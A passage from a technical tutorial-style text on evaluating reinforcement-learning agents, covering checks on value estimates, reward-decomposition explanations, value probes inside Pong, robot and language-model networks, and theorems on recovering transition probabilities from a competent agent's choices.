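The most direct way to check a value estimate for a state is to run the policy many times from that state and average the returns. A tester can't do this for every state, but can group states by their estimates. If the estimates are well calibrated, returns average about 0.9 across the states with an estimate of 0.9.

Calibrated value estimates can still miss differences between states. In the original corridor, if half the runs start at A and half at B, an estimate of 0.95 for both is perfectly calibrated, even though A and B have different values. To rank actions correctly, the errors also have to be small compared with the gap between the actions' values. Estimates of 0.85 for moving right at A and 0.86 for moving left are each within 0.05 of the truth, but they favour the wrong action.

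Test runs can also miss rare conditions in which a controller does badly. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a system that searches for such conditions. It looks for large regret, which is how far the controller's return falls below the best return that any of several established methods achieves under the same conditions. A total outage doesn't produce large regret, because every method would fail.

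REGUARD found conditions in which three controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. On one fast link with occasional packet loss, the Sage controller delivered 94% less data than BBR, the method it was meant to replace. Simple rules that override the controller in risky states closed 79% to 85% of the gaps in the first round. Such a search shows that a controller can fail at least this badly, but it doesn't rule out worse failures.

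### The Bellman residual

The Bellman residual provides another check on value estimates, and it needs only single transitions rather than complete runs. It is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. For a fixed policy, one side is a state's estimated value, and the other is the expected sum of the reward and the discounted estimate for the next state. If the residual is zero in every state, the estimates are exactly right.

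If it is small, they can still be far off. The error in one state is at most the residual plus γ times the largest error in the states that follow. If no residual exceeds ε, the largest error E therefore satisfies E ≤ ε + γE, which gives

E ≤ ε / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a residual of 0.1 allows an error of 10.

Errors this large are possible because they can cancel out in the residual. If an agent goes back and forth between two states and never earns anything, both states are worth 0. If the estimates are 10 and 10, the residual is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1 in each state. If they are 0.1 and −0.1, its size is 0.199 in each. The estimates that are wrong by 10 therefore look better than those wrong by 0.1. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found that the size of the residual is only weakly related to the accuracy of the values, even when the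 tester checks every state and action.

They also show that with limited data, infinitely many wrong value estimates can have zero residual. Suppose a log from the corridor contains only the move from A to B. Estimates of 90 for A and 100 for B satisfy the equation for that move just as well as 0.9 and 1 do. The residual is useful for finding mistakes, but a low residual on logged data is weak evidence that the values are right.

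### Overestimation

Q-learning tends to make values too high because it takes the maximum of uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The higher estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. Q-learning uses this maximum to update the previous state's value, so the error spreads to earlier states.

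A common remedy, Double DQN, chooses the action with one copy of the network and scores it with another. If their errors were independent, the average in this example would be 0. But the second copy is an older version of the first, so their errors overlap and some bias can remain. A tester can look for this bias by checking whether the estimates at the start of episodes are consistently higher than the returns that follow.

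### When nobody can safely run the policy

When a trial run is too risky, for example because a bad controller would cut off real users, off-policy evaluation can estimate the new policy's value from records of an old policy's behavior.

The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely than the old one to produce. For each move, the tester divides the new policy's probability of the action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios over the episode. Suppose the old policy in the corridor flips a fair coin, the new one always moves right, and every episode starts at A. An episode of two right moves has weight 2 × 2 = 4, and every other episode has weight 0. A quarter of the episodes consist of two right moves, and each of these episodes has a return of 0.9, so the weighted average is 0.25 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.9, which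 is the new policy's true average return.

In a task with 20 such moves, only about one recorded episode in a million would match the new policy, and its weight would be about a million. The estimate would be right on average, but nearly every data set would give 0. Testers can instead fit a value function to the recorded moves. This avoids the large weights, but the fitted values can again be wrong while leaving no residual. "Doubly robust" methods combine the weights with a fitted value function, and are right on average if either the fitted values or the old policy's probabilities are correct. None of these methods provides evidence about an action that the old policy never took.

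Another option for networks is to replay traces, as Patel and colleagues do. This assumes that the recorded conditions would have been the same whatever the controller did. The assumption is fairly reasonable for one person's video stream, but less so when many controllers compete for the same link and react to each other.

### What people learn from the bars

Researchers usually display a decomposed Q-value as a bar chart, with one bar per reward type. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested such charts on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object it would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw reward bars, one saw saliency maps showing what the agent's network was sensitive to, one saw both, and one saw neither. At the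 end, the participants described how the agent made decisions.

People who saw reward bars gave better descriptions than people who didn't, but only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with neither. Prediction results were mixed. Everyone in the bars-only group got the same decision wrong. On three other decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate, and it ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined (17 times against 10).

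Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced this to SARSA, a learning method whose value estimates account for the random moves an agent makes while exploring. The trained agent had stopped making those moves, so its bars showed values for a policy it no longer followed.

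Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked 127 people about agents that drove on a highway and 159 about agents that played Pac-Man. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritized. Reward bars improved accuracy in both games compared with videos of the agent. For one driving agent, which earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants judged the priorities correctly 44% to 55% of the time with bars and 18% to 26% with videos. Their confidence did not increase correspondingly.

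Septon and colleagues concede that the task may have suited the bars too well, since a bar chart of rewards nearly shows the answer. Their agents also learned each component separately, as in HRA. The bars therefore show the numbers the agent adds up when it chooses, but those numbers can include rewards it will never collect. Neither study tested causal explanations, which come up below with strategy-game agents.

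### Rewards that interact and weights that change

Reward decomposition requires a reward that is a sum of components. If a streaming controller receives a reward of 1 only when a chunk is both sharp and uninterrupted, there is no correct way to divide that 1 between sharpness and smoothness. A designer can assign half to each or all to one, which changes the bars in the chart but not the agent's behaviour.

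Even when the reward is a sum, analysts can't use the bars to predict how an agent would behave if the weights changed. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) splits the value of a player's action into parts, such as the value of shots, and lets analysts change the weight of each part. According to the paper, changing the weights only tests how sensitive the existing estimates are, and doesn't give the values under a new policy.

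In the corridor with two exits, the best policy under the original rewards always moves right, so at B the coin component is zero for both actions. Doubling the coins' value to 1.2 leaves that component at zero, and moving right still has the higher estimated value, 1 compared with 0.81. But an agent retrained with the new coin value would take the coin exit from A. Moving left from B would then be worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so the agent would move left there too. An operator who changes the weight on stalling therefore has to retrain the controller, then train a new predictor on its runs.

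## Finding value estimates inside neural networks: Pong, robots and language models

CrystalBox trains a second network to predict a controller's future reward, but the controller's own network may already compute something similar. An actor-critic agent is built to output a value estimate. Language models trained without a critic and robot policies trained only to imitate people have no value output, so any estimate they make must be in their internal activations.

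In an early study of this kind, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an actor-critic agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which a character has to reach a coin without touching enemies or buzzsaws. They traced the value output back to the parts of the image that raised or lowered it, and found features inside the network that responded to coins, enemies and buzzsaws. When they edited the weights to make the network blind to buzzsaws, the agent ran into them more often. This showed that the policy relied on the buzzsaw features, but because the policy and value outputs shared the same layers, it did not show that the policy relied on the value estimate.

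### Training a value probe

To train a value probe, researchers record a network's activations in many states, along with what happened afterwards. The simplest method is regression on final outcomes. Each state is labeled with the discounted return that followed it, and the probe learns to predict that label from the activations. In the corridor, if the agent always moves right, the labels are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. If outcomes depend on chance, the labels are noisy, but a probe fitted to enough of them approximates the average.

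Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead uses the probe's own next prediction as a target. Training moves the estimate for A towards 0.9 times the estimate for B, and the estimate for B towards the final reward of 1. The gap between an estimate and its target is the TD error.

Each update should treat the target as fixed. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to X, which always ends in success, or to Y, which always ends in failure. With no discounting, the correct values are 0.5 for the first state, 1 for X and 0 for Y. A probe that minimises the sum of squared TD errors by adjusting estimates and targets together gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 instead, because the squares of two small errors add up to less than the square of one large error.

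### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose the corridor agent's activations contain a number that is 0 at A and 1 at B, and the agent moves right whatever the number is. A probe that computes 0.9 + 0.1 × the number predicts the value perfectly, although the agent neither estimates value nor uses the number. The same problem arises in any network that keeps enough information about the state, because the probe can compute the value from that information. Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, reduce this risk but don't remove it.

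Researchers can estimate how much of a result comes from the probe or the input by training the same probe on an untrained network's activations, or on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. Raw accuracy can also mislead when one state is much more common than the others. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which probes agents for the hidden state of their task, measures the fraction of the gap between always guessing the most common state and perfect accuracy that a probe closes. If that guess is right 90% of the time, a probe with 95% accuracy scores 0.5.

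These controls test whether the activations contain the information. Testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention, such as changing the activations along the probe's direction and comparing the effect on behaviour with that of a random change of the same size. Researchers use similar probes and interventions to study planned moves, as in the Sokoban agent discussed below.

Ablation is a cruder intervention that sets some neurons to zero. It can harm the network's performance even when the information in those neurons doesn't matter, because later layers may never have received a zero there during training.

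### Three neurons that play Pong

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents small enough to examine neuron by neuron. Their first layers had fixed random weights and turned the Pong screen into 3,136 numbers. These numbers fed into two trained layers of 64 neurons each, followed by separate policy and value outputs. One agent used only three neurons in the first trained layer and won by an average of 19.4 points, close to the maximum of 21. Four similar agents each used between four and eight.

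| Neuron | Separation of actions (Fisher ratio) | Correlation with value |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.724 | 0.513 |
| 47 | 0.801 | 0.277 |
| 54 | 0.014 | 0.516 |

The Fisher ratio compares how much a neuron's average activation differs between actions with how much its activation varies within each action. Neuron 54's average activation is almost the same whether the agent moves up, moves down or stays still. But when Norton removed the neuron, the agent's average score fell from 19.4 to 7.4. Norton concludes that neuron 54 encodes value and that the other two mainly support the choice of action.

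The drop in score doesn't support that conclusion. During play, the agent acts on its policy output, which doesn't depend on the value output. If neuron 54 had affected only the value output, removing it would not have lowered the score. The 12-point loss shows that the neuron affects the policy, though it may have other effects too.

A neuron can matter to the policy even if its Fisher ratio is zero. Suppose an agent moves up when neuron P is more active than neuron Q, and down otherwise. It moves up when the activations of P and Q are 2 and 1, or 4 and 3, and down when they are 0 and 1, or 2 and 3. Q averages 2 for both actions, so its Fisher ratio is zero, and Q alone doesn't predict the action. But when P is 2, the action depends on Q.

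The correlations don't single out neuron 54 either, because neuron 42 correlates with value almost as strongly and also separates the actions well. Norton then trained a small network to predict value from all three neurons, and its predictions accounted for 99.3% of the variation in value (R² = 0.993). "Value" here appears to be the agent's own value output. If so, the high R² is unsurprising, because almost all the information that output receives about the screen must pass through these three neurons. Predicting the actual returns would have been a harder test.

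The neuron may still have formed because of the value output, since training used errors in both outputs to adjust the shared layers. Norton could test this by training an agent whose value errors don't affect those layers and checking whether a similar neuron appears.

### Value signals in robot policies

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers train them to imitate demonstrations, without any reward. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) asked if these models nevertheless contain information about whether an attempt will succeed.

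Their main data came from 1,400 successful and failed attempts at LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated tasks such as pushing a plate or opening a drawer. Every frame of a failed attempt got the label 0. The last frame of a successful attempt got 1, and earlier frames got lower labels, down to 0.37 a hundred steps before the end. The researchers trained linear probes on these 311,719 frames without changing the policies. They tested the probes on new attempts at familiar tasks and on tasks left out of the training data.

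| What the probe read | R² on familiar tasks | R² on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (robot policy) | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Pi0.5 (robot policy) | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 (image model) | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP (image and text model) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Pi0 (robot policy) | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Robot's own joint and gripper state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the attempt completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
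| Identity of the task | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DINOv2 and CLIP, which are not robot policies, did nearly as well as the best policies. Even an untrained random projection reached about 70% of the best score on new tasks. Much of the signal must therefore come from how the scene looks, and only a modest part from anything specific to a robot policy. The probes also transferred badly to new tasks on another benchmark, RobotWin. Probes on Pi0.5's visual features had an R² of 0.87 on familiar tasks but −0.85 on new ones, which is worse than always predicting the average.

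A probe could also succeed by recognizing which tasks are easier or how much time has passed, since later frames of a successful attempt have higher labels. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step. The main Pi0.5 probe gave the higher score to the frame with the higher label in 94.2% of 4,605 pairs, so neither task identity nor elapsed time can explain its success.

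The shuffled control adds little, though, because it randomly swaps which frame in each pair counts as the better one, so any scoring rule would get about 50%. Running CLIP or the random projection on the same pairs would have shown how much of the 94.2% depends on the policy.

The researchers also changed the written instruction while keeping the image the same. A value estimate should usually fall when the new instruction doesn't match what the robot has been doing. One probe scored the original instruction higher than the changed one in only 53.7% of cases, and two other versions of the probe scored the original slightly lower on average. The probe seems to respond more to how promising the scene looks than to whether the robot is achieving the stated goal.

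Finally, they used the probe to choose actions. At each decision, Pi0.5 proposed 16 sequences of movements, and a simulator ran the first five actions of each. If any completed the task, the selector chose the one with the highest probe score. Otherwise it put the probe score and the simulated reward on a common scale and added them. The table shows success rates.

| Task | Pi0.5's usual choice | Random choice from 16 | Selector |
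|---|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 26.7% | 33.7% | 44.3% |
| Wine rack | 35.7% | 36.0% | 44.0% |

On a third task, opening a middle drawer, the selector was only 2 percentage points better than random choice. The gains on the first two tasks are statistically significant, but the selector had the advantage of looking ahead in a simulator. The main comparison doesn't include a selector that used the simulator without the probe, so we can't tell how much the probe contributed. The selector also took more than twenty times as long as Pi0.5's usual method.

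### Value neurons in language models

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for value estimates in models answering questions, including mathematics and science questions. They define a state as the question plus everything the model has written so far, and its value as the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Their probe is a small neural network that reads one layer of the model and is trained by TD. They mainly tested it before the model had written anything.

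To find the neurons that mattered most to the probe, they added up the sizes of the weights connecting each neuron to the probe's hidden units. They then removed the neurons with the smallest totals from the probe's input and tested it again. Its AUROC hardly fell even with fewer than 1% of the neurons left, which they call value neurons. They used the same method to find "dopamine neurons", which track how much each new paragraph changes the chance of a correct answer. Both names are analogies with the brain.

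The predictions were only moderately accurate. Over four models and two benchmarks, the AUROC averaged 0.67 for value neurons, 0.62 for question length, 0.60 for a linear probe on the full layer and 0.52 for asking the model how confident it was. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model, question length had a higher AUROC than the value neurons on both benchmarks. After the model had finished its answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8. AUROC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether the estimates are calibrated against actual returns.

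The ablations had much larger effects. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 75.2% of problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark. Its accuracy fell to 37.0% when Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2, and to 1.2% when they did so in layer 5. Removing the same number of random neurons from any one of layers 2 to 5 left accuracy between 73.4% and 77.0%. They also ablated several kinds of neurons and weights known for extreme values or outsized influence. In layer 2, this lowered accuracy by at most 9.4 percentage points.

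Removing the value neurons in layer 2 also reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specifically related to reward. The difference could also arise because the mathematics problems need longer answers. If removing the neurons added a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a ten-token answer would avoid such a mistake 98% of the time, but a 500-token solution would do so only 37% of the time.

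One of their controls gives a reason not to assume that the neurons a probe ranks highest are the ones a network needs. They trained another probe to predict the model's next token and removed the top 1% of neurons by that probe's ranking. The model's accuracy didn't fall on average, even though all the model does is produce the next token.

The paper's abstract refers to causal evidence, but its discussion of the ablations calls them preliminary. The paper leaves two problems to future work: the selected neurons might change if the probe were trained on different answers, and they might overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations.

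The second problem also affects the evidence on transfer. About 44% of the top 1% of value neurons in the original Qwen model were also in the top 1% in two versions tuned by reinforcement learning, against about 1% expected by chance. The neurons for mathematics and science questions also overlapped more than chance would predict. The overlap between models suggests that reinforcement learning did not create the value neurons, but neurons with large activations could also stay in the same places across tasks and related models. A more direct test applied a probe trained on MATH500 to GSM8K, which also consists of mathematics problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.69, slightly above the 0.66 for question length.

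Using the dopamine probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates, three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random and 67.3% when they judged the candidates themselves.

### How the three studies compare

| Network | Decoding | Causal effect | Practical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong agent | Nearly perfect, probably because of the architecture | Neuron 54 affects the policy | Not tested |
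| Robot policies | Good on familiar tasks, but image models do nearly as well | No change to the policy's activations | Better choices on two of three hard tasks, with a simulator's help |
| Language models | Moderate before the answer, better after it | Ablation badly damages reasoning, for uncertain reasons | Slightly better confidence estimates and better choice of steps |

None of the three studies shows that a network chooses an action because its internal value estimate favours that action. To show this, researchers would have to change the estimate and see the choice change with it.

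### When the agent acts against the decoded value

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tried this with language models acting as agents. In one task, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid. It sees only the neighbouring cells but keeps a record of what it has seen. They defined the value of a move by the shortest remaining route on the part of the map seen so far. A linear probe picked the best move in about 98% or more of states for all three models. In 34% to 58% of states, the probe was right and the agent chose a worse move. The agent was right and the probe wrong in less than 2% of states.

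The researchers trained the probe on correct answers, which gave it an advantage over the agent. But it also ranked moves correctly when a known wall forced a detour, making the straight-line distance misleading. A probe that only takes a weighted sum would have difficulty doing this unless the network had already computed something about the route.

Changing the activations along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the agent's choices. This can happen even when the network does use value. For example, two neurons might always carry the same value estimate, with the policy using only the first and the probe using only the second. The probe would then be perfectly accurate, but changing the second neuron would not affect the agent's choices.

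Luo and colleagues had more success with a method called Natural Value Transport. They compared the activations for matched observations in which a cell was blocked or free, and learned how the activations change when the values of the moves change. Adding these changes to the later layers shifted the agent's choices more reliably, while random changes of the same size did not. When the probe chose which move to favour, the weakest model's success rate on the grid rose from 14% to 30%. But marking a cell as blocked changes the agent's information about the map as well as the values, so the agent may have been responding to an apparent wall rather than to the changed values.

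### Using a value probe in training

For some purposes, a probe only has to be accurate. When a language model is trained on rewards, the training algorithm usually subtracts a baseline, which is the expected reward for that question. If a correct answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, and the model gets a question right 90% of the time, the rewards after subtraction are 0.1 and −0.9. GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question as the baseline, and actor-critic methods use the critic's estimate.

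In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) replace both with a linear probe on the model's activations and its uncertainty about each token. Their method, POISE, samples two answers per question and estimates the baseline for each answer from the activations from the other, because a baseline that depended on its own answer could bias the training. When Choi and colleagues removed this precaution and sampled one answer per question, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 50.1 to 40.7.

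Across 17 benchmarks, POISE averaged 58.1 with one model and 49.9 with another, compared with 56.8 and 48.0 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The probe learns from recent answers throughout training because the value of a question changes as the model gets better at answering it.

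## Recovering transition probabilities from an agent's choices

A value estimate depends on where the agent's moves lead, but those destinations can't be determined from the value alone. In the corridor, a value of 0.9 at A could mean that two certain moves lead to G, or that a single jump reaches G nine times out of ten and otherwise ends the episode. The transition function distinguishes these cases, but many trained agents have no component that outputs it.

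Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an observer can recover the transition probabilities from an agent's choices if the agent is good at a wide enough range of goals. IRL, by contrast, infers the reward from the transitions and the choices.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem is about goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal along with the history so far and return an action. The environment is an MDP without a reward function or discount factor. A simple goal is a condition on the state or action that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives joined by "or". In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

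The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 has to achieve it at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues also assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. They assume, too, that the agent sees the full state and doesn't randomise. In the corridor, the agent can't get from G to any other state because the episode ends there, so from here on we change the example to let the agent walk back out of G.

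### One transition, ten trials

Suppose the floor is slippery, so a right move from A reaches B with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent at A. A tester who doesn't know this probability gives the agent an either-or goal. The agent has to try the right move from A ten times, returning to A whenever it leaves, and finish with either at most k successes or more than k. Its first action, which doesn't count as a trial, commits it to "at most k" if it moves right or "more than k" if it moves left.

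After the first action, the agent can't influence the number of successes, because it has to move right at A and has unlimited time to get back there. The best chance of meeting each commitment therefore depends only on the 0.7, through the binomial distribution.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | left |
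| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |

The tester repeats the question with different values of k and looks only at the first action. An optimal agent switches to "at most k" at k = 7, so the tester estimates the probability as 7/10, or 0.7. This estimate equals the true probability only by chance, since any true probability from about 0.65 to 0.74 would produce a switch at 7. The paper's algorithm subtracts 0.5 from k before dividing by 10, which gives 0.65.

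An imperfect agent may switch in the wrong place, but its failure rate limits how wrong it can be. With a failure rate of δ = 0.5, the agent could switch at 6, where it accepts a chance of 0.35, because that is more than half of the 0.65 available. It could also switch at 8, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. It couldn't switch at 5, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85. The estimate is therefore 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. With a failure rate below about 0.38, the agent has to switch at 7.

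### The error bound

For an agent with failure rate δ up to depth n, where n is greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that the estimate P̂ of any transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

When δ is 0 and P is 0.7, the bound is about 0.22 for a goal of depth n = 10 and 0.065 for n = 100. Each trial takes two sub-goals, one for getting to A and moving right and one for the outcome, and the opening signal adds another. Ten trials therefore make a goal of depth 21, for which the bound is 0.145.

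The proof locates the median number of successes, which is where an optimal agent switches. The median of any distribution lies within one standard deviation of its mean. Here the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1.45, which gives a bound of 0.145 when divided by the ten trials. An agent with a higher failure rate can switch further from the median, which widens the bound. For nearly optimal agents and large n, Richens and colleagues derive a tighter bound that shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

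Longer goals are more revealing because smaller mistakes can lower the agent's chance of winning. With ten trials, an agent that believes the probability is 0.65 also switches at 7, so its mistake has no effect. With 1,000 trials, it would switch at 650. It would then be betting on at most 650 successes when the true average is 700, with less than a one in a thousand chance of winning.

Even a competent agent's choices may not reveal rare events. If the right move has a 1% chance of dropping the agent through the floor, the most likely number of falls in ten trials is zero, so the tester estimates the probability as zero. An optimal agent's choices don't distinguish a 1% risk from no risk unless the goal involves at least 69 trials. To detect unlikely accidents, a tester therefore needs an agent that is competent at very long goals.

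### Extraction from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent took random actions for 500 to 10,000 steps, estimated the transition probabilities from the results, and planned with those estimates. The experiment used ten agents for each amount of experience, and the extraction algorithm had access only to their choices.

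It used a simpler question than the one above. For the right move at A, the tester would offer the agent a choice between ten successes and m failures in a row. The chance of ten successes is 0.7¹⁰ = 0.028, and the chance of m failures is 0.3 for m = 1, 0.09 for m = 2 and 0.027 for m = 3. An optimal agent therefore switches to the ten successes at m = 3, and the algorithm calculates a probability of 0.72 from that switch.

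The table shows the average error over all transitions.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error throughout, but increasing the depth beyond 50 made little difference. By then the algorithm had presumably recovered the agent's own estimates almost exactly, so the remaining error came from those estimates. Richens and colleagues also calculated the greatest depth at which each agent kept its average failure rate at 0.04. The error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem would suggest.

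The theorem didn't apply to these agents. At every depth and with every amount of experience, they failed some goals completely, so their failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee. The method still worked, which is encouraging. But the agents were planners with an explicit table of transition probabilities, so the experiment shows that the table can be recovered from their choices. It doesn't test whether a network trained without a model has anything similar.

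### Agents that look one step ahead

A second theorem in the paper covers myopic agents, which pursue only the outcome of their next action. Even if they choose perfectly, their choices put no limit on any transition probability. For example, if a perfect myopic agent at A has to be at B on the next step and moves right, then moving right is at least as likely as moving left to reach B. But both probabilities could be near 0 or near 1, and if they were equal, the agent could have chosen either action. Questions about repeated attempts avoid this problem because they compare a probability with a fixed threshold instead of another unknown probability.

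An ordinary reward-maximising agent falls between the myopic agent and the general one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an observer who initially considers all transition functions equally likely, then learns the optimal policy for a single reward function. With n states and m actions, the observer gains n · log₂ m bits of information. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits about 1,900 independent transition probabilities. An agent that plays one game very well may therefore reveal very little about the game's dynamics. The theorem about general agents depends on the agent's ability to take on many different goals.

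### Random choices, hidden states and simpler goals

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions and reduces the set of goals.

For agents that randomise, the tester reads the probability of each first action and finds where "at most k" becomes more likely than "more than k". The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that flips a coin on every either-or goal makes the right commitment half the time and so can have a failure rate of at most 0.5 while knowing nothing about the floor. Below that limit, the error bound still shrinks as one over the square root of the number of trials, but it is looser. With P = 0.7, a failure rate of 0 and ten trials, the bound is 0.32 instead of 0.145.

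Surprisingly, the same guarantee holds if the agent can't fully observe its state, even if it can't tell A from B. Cifuentes explains that the agent doesn't need to navigate, because if it moves at random for long enough, it will complete its ten trials without ever knowing it. The agent needs knowledge only for its first action, when it has to judge which commitment is more likely to succeed. The result relies on the goals being stated in terms of the true states and on the agent having unlimited time. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked alike, an optimal agent would not have to know any transition probabilities. A time penalty might also make the result false.

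The third change makes the goals much simpler. With ten trials, there are 1,024 possible orders of success and failure, and the original either-or goal lists all of them, divided between the two commitments. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of successes or a run of failures, as in the experiment above. For agents that don't randomise, the error then shrinks as log n / n, which is faster than the original general bound but not faster than the rate of about 1/n that Richens and colleagues derived for nearly optimal agents. He requires a failure rate below one half here too, though only to simplify the proof.

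### Agents that are good at some goals and bad at others

Requiring a single failure rate to hold for every goal is demanding, because small shortfalls compound. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no suboptimal agent whose choice depends only on the goal and the current state can keep its failure rate below any fixed level at every depth. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on one sub-goal does only about half as well as possible on 69 independent repetitions.

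One response, in *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026), is to bound the average error over all transitions using the average failure rate over all the either-or questions. The result also allows agents to randomise. For one convenient choice of the bound's constants, an average failure rate of 0.04 contributes about 0.06 to the bound. That contribution doesn't shrink with longer goals, but the other terms shrink as the number of trials grows. The bound accommodates agents like those in the experiment, which failed some goals completely but did well on average. However, the tester no longer has a guarantee about any particular transition.

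Nayebi also treats hidden states differently from Cifuentes. Nayebi's tests concern what the agent will observe, so two environments with different hidden dynamics can require the same behaviour. A tester therefore can't recover the transition probabilities, but can conclude that the agent's memory must distinguish between histories that lead to clearly different predictions.

Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. They ask the agent to choose between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. In the ten-trial example, an optimal agent's choices imply a probability between 0.64 and 0.73. The tester compares this range with a trusted value from a simulator or from logged data. The transition passes because the true value, 0.7, falls inside the range. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.68. If the agent believed the probability was 0.5, its choices would imply a range of 0.45 to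 0.55, and the transition would fail. For an optimal agent, the error with ten trials is guaranteed to be at most 0.045, less than a third of the original bound.

This is verification rather than inference, because the tester must already know the answer. It is useful because it shows where the agent can be trusted. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and the agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. These are only two tasks, but they illustrate how an agent can do well on one route while being badly wrong about the rest of the maze.

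*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for robots that follow instructions. It proves that an agent that achieves its intended outcomes across a range of tasks must have a partial model covering the actions that can achieve those outcomes.

### What the recovered probabilities describe

Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for anything from a learned simulator to a video generator, and that some would say a policy contains one implicitly. Richens and colleagues use "contain" in their original title to mean that the policy determines the transition probabilities to within a known error, which is less than the word suggests. They state that this doesn't show that the agent uses those probabilities to plan. An enormous table listing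 the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Evidence that an agent plans has to come from inside the network, as with the Sokoban agent discussed below.

The recovered numbers also describe the environment, and not necessarily the agent's beliefs. The tester assumes that the agent is competent and infers what the environment must be like for the agent's choices to be good. If the agent switches at k = 5, a tester who trusts it will conclude that the right move succeeds half the time. If the move actually succeeds 70% of the time, that conclusion is false, although it may accurately describe what the agent believes.

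Richens and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers the agent's beliefs if the tester instead assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model. The queries, arithmetic and error bound stay the same. The tester can't tell from the answers which assumption is correct, and so has to compare the agent's success with what was achievable.

That comparison is awkward because calculating a failure rate requires knowing how well the best policy would do, which depends on the transition probabilities the method is supposed to find. A tester who can run the agent in the environment could also have it move right at A ten times and count the outcomes. The standard error of the resulting proportion is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) = 0.145, the same as the bound for a perfect agent and ten trials.

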